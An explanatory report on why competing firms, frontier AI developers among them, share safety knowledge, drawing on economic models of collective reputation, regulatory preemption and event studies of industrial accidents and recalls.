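# Why rival firms share safety knowledge: collective reputation, the wish to head off regulation, and frontier AI

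## Why would a firm give its safety knowledge to a rival?

Firms that compete for the same customers sometimes share safety knowledge, meaning the techniques, test methods, threat warnings and accident lessons that make failures less likely or less harmful. They share much of it through trade associations and similar bodies, though engineers also telephone each other.

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have started to do the same. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) gives two examples. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, runs a voluntary arrangement through which its members share information. Its members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models.

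People who study business and regulation often give two self-interested reasons why a firm would share safety knowledge with a rival. A disaster at one firm can damage the whole industry's reputation, so a firm that helps a rival avoid one also protects itself. Visible voluntary safety work may also persuade governments to hold off on binding rules. Both explanations are plausible, but it is less clear that either motive is strong enough to outweigh the good commercial reasons firms ordinarily have for keeping safety knowledge private.

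### The case for keeping it

A firm pays engineers and testers for months to create safety knowledge, and customers who care about safety may then prefer its product. If it shares that knowledge with a competitor, it loses that advantage and saves the competitor the expense. A firm that helps its rivals avoid accidents also forgoes a competitive gain, because some of a rival's customers switch to other firms after an accident.

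The general problem, as Lenox (2003) describes it in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, is that if a firm bears extra costs for the public's benefit and gets nothing back, cheaper rivals will eventually drive it out of the market.

Yet firms do give away knowledge they paid to develop, sometimes deliberately. Von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, interviewed managers at eleven American steel minimills, plants that melt scrap in electric furnaces. Managers at ten of them said their staff routinely traded proprietary process know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. Some firms had even trained a competitor's workers free of charge. Von Hippel had added the eleventh to the sample because others in the industry named it as an exception. Engineers generally kept back whatever seemed vital to their own firm's position, but shared what was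 useful but not crucial if the caller seemed likely to return the favour. Aerospace engineers described the same habit, except that they stopped talking when a big government contract was coming up and resumed once somebody had won it.

This evidence concerns cost-saving techniques in the steel industry and was self-reported, mostly by telephone, so it supports few firm conclusions about safety. Von Hippel suggests that rivals may gain by widely sharing information about hazards, such as chemical firms' knowledge of the dangers of dioxin, but offers no data.

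Secrets also leak. *Why Users Often Freely Reveal Their Innovations* (von Hippel, 2005) cites a study of 100 American firms in which the detailed workings of a new product or process generally got out within about a year. If so, a firm that shares its knowledge often gives up only a short lead, though a year's lead may still be well worth defending.

### What the giver loses

How much a gift costs depends on what is in it, and here it helps to separate techniques, tests, warnings and accident accounts.

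A firm usually has the most to lose when it shares a technique. Suppose an AI developer finds a training method that stops its model from helping with weapons without also making it refuse harmless chemistry questions. Customers will notice that the model still answers the harmless questions. A rival that receives the method has a better product almost at once, and the developer loses a selling point. Publication carries another risk. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) points out that some research on defending models against deliberate attack is safer unpublished, since attackers could learn from it how to get past the defence. Sharing the method privately with a competitor avoids most of that danger, but each new recipient is another place from which it could leak.

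A firm gives up less by sharing tests and tools than by sharing fixes, because a test only finds the fault and the rival still has to fix it. The firm does lose exclusive use of the test, and the rival may use it on the firm's own product and talk about the results. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted a similar risk in 2025, when each let the other examine its models and both published their findings. They examined only models that had already been released, which Felstead counts as a shortcoming.

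A developer should lose even less by sharing a warning. If it learns that some trick gets models to ignore their safeguards, it has usually put little work into that discovery, and the same trick may well work on everyone's models. By warning a rival, it gives up only the chance that the rival is harmed alone, and perhaps has to admit that its own defences had a weakness. Even so, *FLARE-AI* (2026), which surveyed how organisations handle reports of flaws in AI systems, found little evidence that developers pass such reports to competitors, and names competitive incentives as one reason a developer may withhold them. The survey could easily have missed confidential exchanges, but its finding suggests that having little to lose is not enough to make developers share warnings.

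An account of a firm's own accident may reveal nothing that helps a competitor win customers, and it can be the most instructive thing the firm has to offer, since it lets others avoid repeating the mistake. But the firm risks the account reaching a court, a regulator or a newspaper. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, lists liability exposure, antitrust concerns and contractual constraints among the legal barriers to good-faith sharing.

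A motive strong enough to explain why a firm warns a rival may be far too weak to explain why it would give that rival a technique. We therefore can't learn much about why these firms share if we ask only whether they share, and not what.

### Two motives, and three battery makers

Arden, Brill and Coster are three invented companies that sell batteries for storing electricity at home. Arden discovers that a charging fault can start a fire, and its engineers develop a cheap test for it. Brill and Coster don't know about the fault or the test.

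If Arden keeps quiet and a Coster battery burns down a house, some of Coster's customers will switch to Arden. But most buyers cannot tell a safe battery from a dangerous one, and many will decide they do not want any battery in the garage. Arden's sales may then fall even though its own product was safe. This loss is the spillover from Coster's accident, and it arises because the firms have a collective reputation, meaning that outsiders hold one belief about the whole group and apply it to each member. Arden might give Coster the test just to avoid that loss.

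Now suppose the legislature is considering a strict licensing law for home batteries. The law would bind Arden too, however good its record. If all three firms adopt the test and can show that fires have stopped, legislators may drop the bill or settle for a milder one. Arden therefore has a reason to share the test even if every buyer could tell the three brands apart.

The two motives overlap in practice, because a fire that frightens buyers also frightens legislators. Both are also weakened by free riding, which means enjoying a benefit without contributing to it. Brill gets the calmer market and the milder law whether or not it shares anything, so it may prefer to leave that to Arden. Whether Arden still benefits from sharing depends on how its expected losses from a rival's accident or a new law compare with the advantage it gives up.

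### Two meanings of "preemption"

Political scientists call it preemption when a firm like Arden tries to make the licensing law unnecessary. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019) uses the word to mean that firms adopt modest restraints of their own to head off stricter public ones. The rest of this report uses the full name, regulatory preemption.

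In American law, "preemption" has a different meaning: it is the doctrine, grounded in the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, that federal law displaces conflicting state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) describes two forms. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation contains explicit language displacing state law, and implied when courts find that the statute or regulation displaces state law without such language.

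Nearly all the news about "AI preemption" concerns this legal doctrine. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress for a single, light national standard, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which some state AI laws would be preempted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of these is a statute.

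The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The original bill would have barred states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in the areas it covers, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would instead set a federal minimum and leave more protective state laws in force. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

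The two kinds of preemption can conflict. A company that wants federal law to displace state law may welcome a binding national rule if it replaces fifty state ones. A company engaged in regulatory preemption would prefer no rule at all, or at least not a strict one. The same company can pursue both, but lobbying for federal preemption doesn't require it to exchange safety knowledge with anybody. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the Computer & Communications Industry Association pressing its case through committee hearings, a request for a governor's veto and an estimate of savings to the federal budget. Such campaigns show that technology firms care about regulation, but they are not evidence that firms help each other with safety to avoid being regulated.

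### Other reasons to share

If Arden does hand over its test, that alone doesn't prove it was motivated by reputation or the fear of new rules. It could have done so for several other reasons, which anyone who claims either motive has to rule out.

A firm may share safety knowledge because the law already requires it. Felstead notes that the European Union's AI Act imposes evaluation, mitigation and reporting duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and that such duties raise safety practice across firms in a coordinated way. Compulsion differs from regulatory preemption, in which firms share to head off a rule that is only threatened. Sharing that begins the day a law takes effect and covers only what the law lists probably comes from compulsion.

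Insurers can have much the same effect without a statute. An insurer that covers several firms pays for all their accidents, so it profits when they learn from one another, and it can make sharing safety knowledge a condition of cover. A change in policy terms shortly before the sharing began would be a sign of this.

A firm may also want its own method to become the industry standard. Von Hippel observes that uniform standards can enlarge a market for everyone in it. The firm whose test the others adopt also benefits because it already passes. This motive would explain fairly well why firms share tests and tools, but it would hardly explain why they disclose their accidents.

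Where skilled staff are scarce, a firm can share safety knowledge to attract recruits and earn scientific credit. Von Hippel recounts that economists explained why programmers give away good code by pointing to their standing among peers and their value on the job market. A firm or its managers can gain reputation in the same way. Credit depends on other people knowing who did the work, so this motive explains signed publications better than confidential warnings.

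Firms may also share knowledge because they face a common outside threat. Domestic producers may trade know-how among themselves and withhold it from foreign competitors, and firms that face the same criminals or spies have an obvious reason to share what they know. In both cases, who is excluded is a clue to the motive. Firms that share for simple reciprocity, as the minimill engineers did, instead exclude those with nothing to give back. *Some like it free* shows that an innovator may have a more cunning motive, revealing technology to rivals so that they wait and imitate it instead of investing in their own innovation.

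Finally, the people who run a firm may care about the public. Lenox expects this to be rare and short-lived, reasoning that shareholders remove altruistic managers or competitors ruin them, but makes an exception for closely held private firms whose owners will accept lower returns. This scepticism may fit frontier AI less well than chemicals or steel. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* notes that reducing large-scale AI risks was an important motivation for the founders of each of the three leading AI companies, and that the values of staff and leaders may produce more safety research than corporate incentives would. Firms' own statements are poor evidence of public concern, however, because it is the motive they most like to claim.

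The reputation motive and regulatory preemption each lead to distinct behavior. A firm worried about collective reputation should be most eager to help the competitor most likely to have an accident, even if that competitor can offer nothing in return. A firm trying to hold off legislation should want legislators to see that it is sharing safety knowledge, and should lose interest in sharing once the bill fails.

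### Sharing knowledge is not agreeing on rules

When Arden gives Coster its test, Coster is free to use it, improve it or ignore it. If all three firms promise never to sell a battery that fails the test, that is self-regulation, in which firms set their own safety rules or programmes. Self-regulation raises problems that giving away knowledge does not, because somebody has to check that members comply and penalise violators. Lenox argues that without explicit penalties, such schemes attract firms that want the reputation that comes with membership but do little to earn it.

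Writers on AI often don't distinguish between sharing safety knowledge and following shared standards. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommends in a single sentence that developers exchange lessons learned and show one another that they comply with norms. The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 separate the two, at least in their wording. In the text quoted by *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), one passage covers sharing information about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, and another commits the companies to a forum for developing and adopting shared standards.

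The distinction matters under American antitrust law. Felstead explains that the offence under the Sherman Act lies in the agreement between competitors. Courts ordinarily condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without weighing their benefits, and assess most others case by case. A developer that independently decides to pause work on a dangerous model therefore runs little legal risk, but courts might treat a contract among several developers to pause together like a cartel's agreement to cut production. Sharing safety knowledge is less risky than a joint pause, but rivals that swap research plans or other commercially sensitive information in the name of safety can still attract an antitrust case. A lawyer's uncertainty about what is allowed may be enough to stop an engineer from contacting a rival.

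The two motives also favor different ways of sharing. A firm that wants to protect the industry's reputation needs only for Coster's batteries to stop catching fire, and private advice to Coster may be enough. Firms that hope to head off a law will tend to want something they can show legislators, such as a signed code or a membership list, because private advice can't impress them.

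## How can a firm's reputation depend on what its rivals do?

Fixing Coster's batteries protects Arden's reputation only if buyers judge Arden partly by what Coster does. This can be a sensible way to judge anyone whose past is hard to see, though it may look like a mistake here because Arden had nothing to do with the fire. It can also do lasting damage, even when everyone involved reasons well.

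### Judging a member by the group

The French economist Jean Tirole believed he was the first to model this formally, in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993). He wanted an explanation other than national character for why officials are far more corrupt in some countries than in others.

His model has a large population of agents, such as officials or contractors. In each period, every agent meets a new principal, someone who wants to hire the agent. The principal can offer a valuable job, which goes badly wrong if the agent cheats, or a lesser job, in which cheating does less harm. Honest agents never cheat, dishonest agents always do, and opportunists weigh the immediate gain from cheating against the valuable jobs they will lose if it comes out. Some agents leave each period, and newcomers with the same mix of types replace them.

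A principal has only some chance of finding out if an agent has cheated before, and she can't tell whether he is new to the group. A clean record may therefore mean that he is honest, or that he cheated and nobody noticed. To judge which is more likely, she has to consider how common cheating is in the group. Tirole points out that the group's record matters only when principals can see part of each agent's past. Principals who could see everything would have no use for the group's record, and agents would have no reason to behave if principals could see nothing.

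Applying Tirole's formulas to some invented numbers shows how much the group can matter. Suppose that 30% of agents are honest, 10% are dishonest and 60% are opportunists. Suppose also that a cheat's past comes to light in half of his meetings, and that one agent in ten leaves each period. An agent with a clean record will then do honest work 94% of the time if the opportunists are behaving, but only 44% of the time if they are cheating.

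Now suppose principals offer the good job only when they are at least 80% confident. If opportunists usually behave, a clean record is enough to get good jobs, so they have a reason to keep theirs clean. But if they usually cheat, a clean record no longer gets anyone a good job, and they have no reason to stop. The same people facing the same incentives can therefore settle into either pattern, and a group that settles into cheating deserves its bad reputation.

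A single bad period can push a group from one pattern into the other. If the temptation to cheat is briefly so strong that every opportunist gives in, those who cheated have little reason to reform once it returns to normal, because their past may surface whatever they do and cheating again adds little to the risk. Newcomers have done nothing wrong, but principals cannot distinguish them from cheats who have not been caught. With the numbers above, even if every newcomer behaved, a clean record would mean honest work only 53% of the time in the first period after the bad one and 70% in the fifth. The figure would not pass 80% until the tenth.

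So a newcomer would have to stay honest through nine periods of lesser jobs before he benefited. If the wait isn't worthwhile, he cheats too, the suspicion never fades, and the next newcomers face the same choice. Tirole (1996), in the journal version of *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, writes of newcomers suffering from the "original sin of their elders" long after those elders have gone.

The trap depends on slow turnover. If agents leave quickly, suspicion fades soon enough for newcomers to wait it out. A short crackdown may not end the trap, because principals will trust the group again only after a run of honest periods. Corruption spreads faster than it recedes in this model, but Tirole calls this an example and not a general result.

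He also applies the model to workers in a single firm. A car buyer doesn't know which workers built the car, so he judges it by the quality of the firm's past cars. The firm dismisses the careless workers it catches. Workers at a firm with a good reputation have more to lose from dismissal, so they take more care. After a period of lax management, the firm may be able to restore its reputation only by replacing its whole workforce, including the honest workers.

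### From officials to industries

*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) describes how management scholars extended the idea of collective reputation from groups of people to groups of firms. King, Lenox and Barnett argued in 2002 that firms in an industry share a "reputation commons". This commons arises when one firm's actions change what observers think of another firm or of the industry as a whole. It does not exist if observers can judge each firm separately from its rivals.

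The word "commons" comes from shared pastures and fisheries, where each user gains by taking more and all of them bear the loss. In *Collective Reputation and Quality*, Winfree and McCluskey (2005) define the counterpart for reputation as selling poor goods at the high price that the group's past quality has earned. Firms can also suffer a sudden loss they did nothing to cause. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, an executive at Amoco, a rival oil company, complained of having to "live with the sins of our brothers" (quoted in Barnett and King).

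In Tirole's model, outsiders judge a member by its group. This fits industries well, since outsiders usually know less about a chemical plant's safety than about its owner's industry. The permanent trap seems less likely in an industry, because it requires that nobody can tell new members from old ones, and a new company has a new name and a founding date. But an industry can seldom expel careless members the way a firm can dismiss careless employees. Barnett and King note that antitrust law often forbids industry bodies from controlling or punishing their member firms.

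### Paying the full cost for a share of the benefit

A shared reputation also gives each firm less reason to improve. Suppose buyers' opinion of home batteries equals the average quality of the n firms that make them. If Arden alone raises its quality by d, buyers' opinion rises by only d/n.

Let d be 12 points on some quality scale, and let each point on the average be worth $100,000 a year to every firm. With three firms, Arden's improvement lifts the average by 4 points and earns Arden $400,000. With thirty firms, the same improvement lifts the average by 0.4 points and earns Arden $40,000. The industry as a whole gains $1.2 million either way. If the improvement costs $300,000 a year, Arden will make it in the small industry and not in the large one. If it costs $600,000, Arden won't make it in either, although the industry would gain twice what Arden spent. (A test that Arden gives to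 every firm can raise all of them at once, which is why sharing knowledge can escape this dilution.)

Winfree and McCluskey work out what happens over time. In their model N identical firms each choose a level of quality, and buyers cannot trace a product to the firm that made it. The shared reputation, R, moves towards the firms' average quality at a speed s, which measures how fast buyers learn. Price, p, rises with reputation, cost, c, rises with quality, q, and firms discount future profits at a rate r. In the long run each firm stops improving where

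p′(R) = (1 + rN/s) × c′(q)

The left side is the extra price from a slightly better reputation, and c′(q) is the extra cost of slightly better quality. The bracket is the return a firm demands before it will spend another dollar on quality. If the discount rate is 5% a year and buyers close half the gap between reputation and actual quality each year, a single firm demands $1.10 for each extra dollar, each firm in a group of three demands $1.30, and each firm in a group of thirty demands $4. Average quality therefore falls as the group grows.

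Group size matters less here than d/n would suggest, because the formula assumes that rivals raise their own quality to match any rise in the shared reputation, so one firm's effort prompts more from the others. Winfree and McCluskey also derive the condition for a firm whose rivals hold their quality fixed. With the same numbers, that firm demands $3.30 in a group of three and $33 in a group of thirty. Rivals probably respond a little to a better reputation, but they have no obvious reason to match it fully, so the true effect of group size may well lie between the two results.

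A single owner of all the firms would choose higher quality than the firms choose separately. Winfree and McCluskey conclude that an enforceable minimum standard set at the quality this owner would choose would leave every firm better off. Earlier researchers, who left out collective reputation, had concluded that producers don't gain from minimum standards. The firms could instead threaten to cut their own quality for a while whenever the group's reputation slips, so that a firm that cheats loses too. But such threats rarely work in large groups, and carrying one out damages the reputation that every firm will need afterwards.

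Their example is the Washington apple. Growers share a sticker that shows where an apple comes from but not how it tastes, and the grading system rewards colour, shape and size. An earlier study by McCluskey and two colleagues, using market data from 1996 to 1999, found that the apples' reputation was still good but declining. The industry then persuaded the state legislature to ban growers from selling the previous year's crop as fresh after 1 October. One packing house sued, and a judge ruled in its favour in 2002.

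The story fits the model but is a weak test of it. Other factors also pushed apple prices down, and nobody can observe how the same growers would have acted in a smaller group. Several large packers also put their own stickers on their fruit, which gives buyers some of the traceability that the model assumes they lack.

An industry's reputation for safety may depend on its worst firm rather than on the average. If one of thirty home battery makers keeps causing house fires, the public is unlikely to judge home batteries safe because the other twenty-nine are careful. *Weak Links and the Management of Reputational Interdependencies*, a study of European chlorine producers, argues that industry reputation is increasingly a "weak link" good, one whose level depends on the worst contributor. Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, cite psychological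 research that offers some support for this. It found that people give extreme members too much weight when they form an impression of a group. If Coster is the weak link, Arden can raise the shared reputation only by improving Coster's batteries, not by further improving its own.

### When a shared name makes firms try harder

A firm can lose interest in quality even when its reputation is its own, so free riding is not the only problem. *The Benefit of Collective Reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2017) compares two firms that sell under separate names with the same two firms selling under a shared name. Each firm is either competent or incompetent, and buyers don't know which. Only a competent firm can invest to improve its product. Buyers see how the last two products turned out, but under the shared name they can't tell which firm made each one.

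An incompetent firm can never make certain products well, such as fine watches. A firm that sells under its own name therefore proves its competence with its first good watch. The next buyer will trust it fully whether its second watch is good or bad, so for the moment the firm gains nothing from making another good one and is tempted to put in less effort.

When two firms share a name, one good watch proves only that at least one of them is competent. Suppose buyers start out 80% sure that each firm is competent, and a competent firm that invests makes a good watch nine times in ten. After two good watches, a buyer is about 94% sure that the firm she meets is competent. After one good and one bad, she is only about 71% sure. Because the second watch still affects her opinion, the firm keeps investing.

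A shared name can also help a firm with a bad record. If competent firms never fail when they invest, one failure under a firm's own name convinces buyers that it is incompetent, and the firm may give up investing. Under a shared name, buyers can't be sure which firm failed, so a good product can still win back some of their trust. In an earlier draft of *The Benefit of Collective Reputation*, Neeman, Öry and Yu (2016) call both the coasting and the giving up "discouragement effects".

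Free riding still weakens the incentive to invest. A firm's product today also affects how a buyer two periods from now judges the shared name, but by then the partner may have made a good product that supports the name instead. A shared name therefore gives a stronger incentive than separate names when firms care enough about the near future compared with the distant future. If incompetent firms can never succeed and competent firms that invest nearly always do, a shared name gives the stronger incentive however patient the firms are.

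The effect of a shared name also depends on what buyers believed at the start. For goods like the watches, where a success proves competence, a shared name helps if buyers are already optimistic about the firms and hurts if they are pessimistic. For goods where a failure proves incompetence, the reverse is true. Safety looks more like the second kind of good, since a disaster can prove much more about a firm than a year without an accident. If so, a shared name should encourage care mainly in industries that people already distrust. But this extrapolates from a model about quality, in which a firm has either its own name or a shared one. Neeman and colleagues acknowledge that real firms often have both: Volkswagen has a strong brand of its own and also benefits from being known as German.

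A shared name can also give buyers more information. *The Economics of Collective Brands* describes small firms that have little reason to invest in quality because each sells too little for buyers to learn much about it. A common brand covers more of the market, so buyers can learn how good its products are. In a model of this kind by Fishman and co-authors, which Neeman and colleagues summarise, this benefit outweighs free riding only if the brand doesn't have too many members.

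These results conflict less than they seem to. Winfree and McCluskey assume that all firms are equally capable, so buyers have no differences in competence to learn about, and no firm can become trusted enough to grow careless. When buyers are unsure how competent firms are, a shared reputation could make two or three firms either more or less careful. It would probably make thirty firms less careful, because each has little effect on the reputation they share.

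### Confusion and blanket penalties

In all these models, outsiders punish the wrong firm because they lack information. Arden could avoid this punishment by supplying that information, perhaps through an independent audit or a label that buyers trust. But a blanket penalty, such as the licensing law for home batteries, would affect Arden even if everybody knew its batteries were safe.

Barnett and King treat such common penalties as a separate reason why one firm's conduct can affect its rivals. Their example is American water-pollution rules, which often set one guideline for a whole industry. Common rules are simpler to administer and leave officials less room for corrupt favours.

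When outsiders cannot tell which firms are at fault, they often penalise the whole industry. The US government could not establish which firms had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers, including those with spotless records, a fee to pay for the Superfund clean-up programme.

Boycotts are less predictable. Activists singled out Starbucks and Nike over conditions at their suppliers, although conditions at their rivals' suppliers were no better and in some cases worse. Yue and Ingram report that campaigners may even prefer to target responsible firms because they are more likely to give in, so a good reputation can add to a firm's risk.

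If outsiders confuse a firm with its rivals, it can spend money on proving that it is different. That proof doesn't help against a blanket penalty. A firm can avoid such a penalty only by preventing the rival's accident or by influencing the penalty, and influencing it comes close to regulatory preemption. The licensing law need not involve collective reputation, since it can pass without anyone thinking worse of Arden, but Arden's loss is still a spillover from Coster's accident. Share-price studies can measure that loss, but they generally can't establish whether confusion or a blanket penalty caused it.

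### What makes a reputation more or less shared

Firms that use similar technology have the most to fear from one another's accidents, partly because outsiders are right to treat an accident at one as evidence about the others. If Coster's fire started in a charging circuit that Arden also uses, a buyer has learned something about Arden. Yue and Ingram report that one market-research firm's index of the energy industry's reputation fell by 25% after BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. They add that similar firms are also the closest competitors. The rivals whose accidents could hurt Arden most are therefore the ones whose customers it could most easily win, so cooperation is awkward between the firms that would benefit from it most.

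A firm's reputation can also suffer from its rivals' failures when outsiders can't accurately measure how each firm performs. When news broke of contaminated spinach, sales fell for all salad products, even those from firms with no contamination. A firm can try to set itself apart by earning a certificate, but Barnett and King explain that this works only if weak firms can't easily qualify, a credible auditor checks compliance, and outsiders can reward the firms that pass.

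Firms under pressure sometimes try to separate themselves from their industry's shared reputation. Winn, MacDonald and Zietsma (2008), in *Managing Industry Reputation*, followed forestry and salmon farming in British Columbia through two decades of environmental protest, using 86 interviews and about 6,000 newspaper articles. Forestry companies at first acted together, paying for a $1 million advertising campaign and a new industry association to run their public relations. From 1998 some forestry firms departed from the industry's position and managed their reputations separately, and salmon farmers began to do the same in 2003. Some firms did this to survive, not merely to gain a competitive advantage.

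Having few firms in an industry can strengthen or weaken each firm's reason to protect the common reputation. Each firm bears more of the damage it does to that reputation and gets more of the benefit from improving it. But outsiders can also tell a few firms apart more easily, and once they judge each firm on its own record, there is less of a common reputation to protect. Firms should therefore have the strongest reason to care about one another's accidents when there are few of them, their products are similar, and outsiders can't check their safety records.

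Outsiders also react more strongly to an accident when the technology is unfamiliar or the industry has had a recent crisis. Barnett and King quote two risk researchers who observed that a train wreck may kill many people but cause little wider alarm, because people understand trains. The researchers contrasted this with a small incident at a nuclear waste store or a genetics laboratory, which can have enormous consequences if people take it as a sign of worse to come. After a crisis, people can react this way to a familiar industry too. Minor breaches of airline security mostly went unnoticed before September 2001, but afterwards they made the news, and the public called for stricter procedures that raised costs across the industry and sometimes reduced demand.

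## Does one firm's disaster in fact hurt its competitors?

One firm's disaster usually hurts its competitors, although their losses from an ordinary accident are small and they sometimes gain instead. Most of the evidence comes from share prices, because investors react to an accident within days, while the lost customers or new rules they fear may take years to affect a firm's accounts.

### How an event study works

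An event study measures how far share prices depart from their expected path after an event. A researcher first works out how a firm's shares usually move with the stock market, using daily returns from about a year before the event. She fits the line

expected return = a + b × market return

where b is how strongly the shares follow the market and a is their average daily drift. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one.

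Suppose Arden's shares have no drift and a b of 1.2. On the day of Coster's fire the market rises by 0.5%, so Arden's shares should rise by 0.6%. They fall by 0.9% instead, an abnormal return of −1.5%. The next day the market and Arden's shares both fall by 1%. Arden's should have fallen by 1.2%, so that day's abnormal return is +0.2%. The cumulative abnormal return over the two days is −1.3%. If Arden was worth $500 million before the fire, investors now think the fire has cost it about $6.5 million.

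The method works only if the event surprised investors and nothing else important happened to the firm on those days. Accidents meet the first condition better than mergers do, since nobody plans them. Choosing how many days to include is harder. Barnett and King point out that the enormous toll of the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, took many days to emerge. A short window can therefore miss part of the harm, but extending it raises the risk that unrelated news affects the result.

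### Ninety-two chemical accidents

Barnett and King used this method to study the American chemical industry from 1980 to 2000. During that period, gas leaking from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people in the deadliest industrial accident on record. Five years later, the industry's American trade association launched Responsible Care, a self-regulation programme whose first code dealt with informing the communities around chemical plants.

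The researchers searched newspapers for fires, leaks and explosions and found 359 possible accidents. They could establish the date, the severity and the firm responsible for 123 of these. They then dropped Bhopal as too extreme, 15 accidents in which nobody was hurt, and 15 that coincided with other company news, such as a change of leadership. For each of the remaining 92, they calculated five-day abnormal returns for the other firms in a sample of 735 with chemical operations.

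Before Bhopal, an average accident, meaning one that injured three or four workers, cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share value. The loss rose to about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, then fell to almost nothing. Over the whole period, an accident that killed an employee cost other firms in the same line a further 0.8%.

These percentages are small, but so was the loss to the firm at fault, whose share price fell by about 1.4% after an average accident. If an industry has ten firms of equal size and the other nine lose 1.1% each, together they lose about seven times as much as the firm that had the accident. That firm's shareholders therefore bear only a small part of the total loss, and its competitors have a reason to care how careful it is.

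Barnett and King also tested whether Responsible Care protected its own members, and found that it protected them no better than non-members. When an accident happened somewhere in the industry, members' shares reacted much as other firms' did. But after the programme began, an accident at a member firm did less harm to the rest of the industry. Members were therefore protecting their competitors, including those that had declined to join, which gave firms an incentive to free ride.

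The smaller spillover doesn't show that chemical plants became safer. An event study measures the harm from each accident that happens, so it doesn't capture accidents that were prevented. Earlier research had found that members cut their pollution no faster than non-members. Barnett and King think better communication is the more likely explanation. Member firms gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising and coordinated the response when something went wrong. One city manager who toured an Exxon plant said he had lost his fears, though not all his scepticism. Barnett and King didn't measure how much members communicated, so their explanation remains a reasonable guess.

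There are also statistical reasons for caution. The analysis explains only 1% to 2% of the variation in returns. This is unsurprising, since share prices move for many reasons besides accidents, and it doesn't make the average wrong. A bigger concern is that the study's 30,751 observations, each one firm after one accident, come from only 92 accidents. Any other news that affected chemical companies in the same week as an accident would have moved hundreds of observations together. Only about 4% of the observations date from before Bhopal, so the 0.3% estimate rests on the least evidence.

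The estimates for the whole period imply that firms in the same line lost about 0.15% after an average accident in which nobody died. They also imply that chemical firms in other lines gained about 0.7%, though those firms had no obvious reason to benefit. The market model may have set expected returns a little too low for the whole sample. If so, the gap of about 0.9 points between the two groups is more reliable than either figure alone.

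The model assumes that the improvement after 1989 was the same for both groups, so anything else that lifted chemical shares after accidents in the 1990s would look like an effect of Responsible Care. Barnett and King did check some other explanations. They found no sign that the spillover shrank because memories of Bhopal were fading. When they allowed for conditions in each year, accidents at member firms still did less harm than they had before the programme.

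### Recalls, a reactor and a car scandal

Recalls of drugs and cars seem to hurt competitors as well. Barnett and King report that Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, found that a portfolio of 50 rival drug companies fell 1% when one company recalled a product. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the firm that had issued the recall. General Motors was much larger than either, so its loss could have been large in dollars but modest as a percentage. But any loss is striking, because General Motors might have expected to sell more cars when a rival issued a recall.

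Not every study finds that recalls hurt even the firm responsible. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2009) lists six studies of how share prices respond to recalls, and one of them, Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988), found no statistically significant fall.

The most studied case of a frightening accident is Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979. Barnett and King report that Hill and Schneeweis (1983) found that a portfolio of all electric utility shares lost value afterwards. *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Utility Bond Risk Premia* (Barrett, Heuson and Kolb, 1986) also describes a dramatic effect on share returns throughout the industry.

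Other researchers have challenged this. *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three-Mile Island Nuclear Accident* reports an analysis that found no abnormal returns. *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* questions the cumulative method an earlier study of the accident used. *The Impact of "Three Mile Island" Upon Electric Utilities' Cost of Capital* found that nuclear utilities' shares followed the market about as closely after the accident as before, and treats the accident as a problem for one firm. That last result doesn't rule out a spillover, because investors could mark down every nuclear utility once without changing how closely its shares follow the market afterward.

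Any spillover was uneven across firms. A comparison of the effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island nuclear accidents on American utilities found larger losses at firms with more nuclear exposure that were already in trouble with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and at firms with reactors near large populations. Investors apparently considered what the accident implied for each firm.

Freedman and colleagues looked at what customers did, rather than at share prices, which reflect what investors expect customers to do. In 2007 the US consumer product regulator announced 276 recalls of toys and other children's products, up from 152 the year before. (The journal version, Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012), gives 212.) Most of the recalled toys contained too much lead, and almost all of them came from China.

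The researchers used monthly sales of infant and preschool toys from 2005 to 2007. Manufacturers that had recalled nothing sold about 25% fewer of these toys at Christmas 2007 than in earlier years. Toys go in and out of fashion quickly, so it is hard to know what they would have sold without the recalls. But book sales were flat that year and video game sales rose by about 43%, so a general slump is unlikely to be the main cause. Parents also moved towards more expensive toys, so manufacturers' revenue fell by less than their unit sales.

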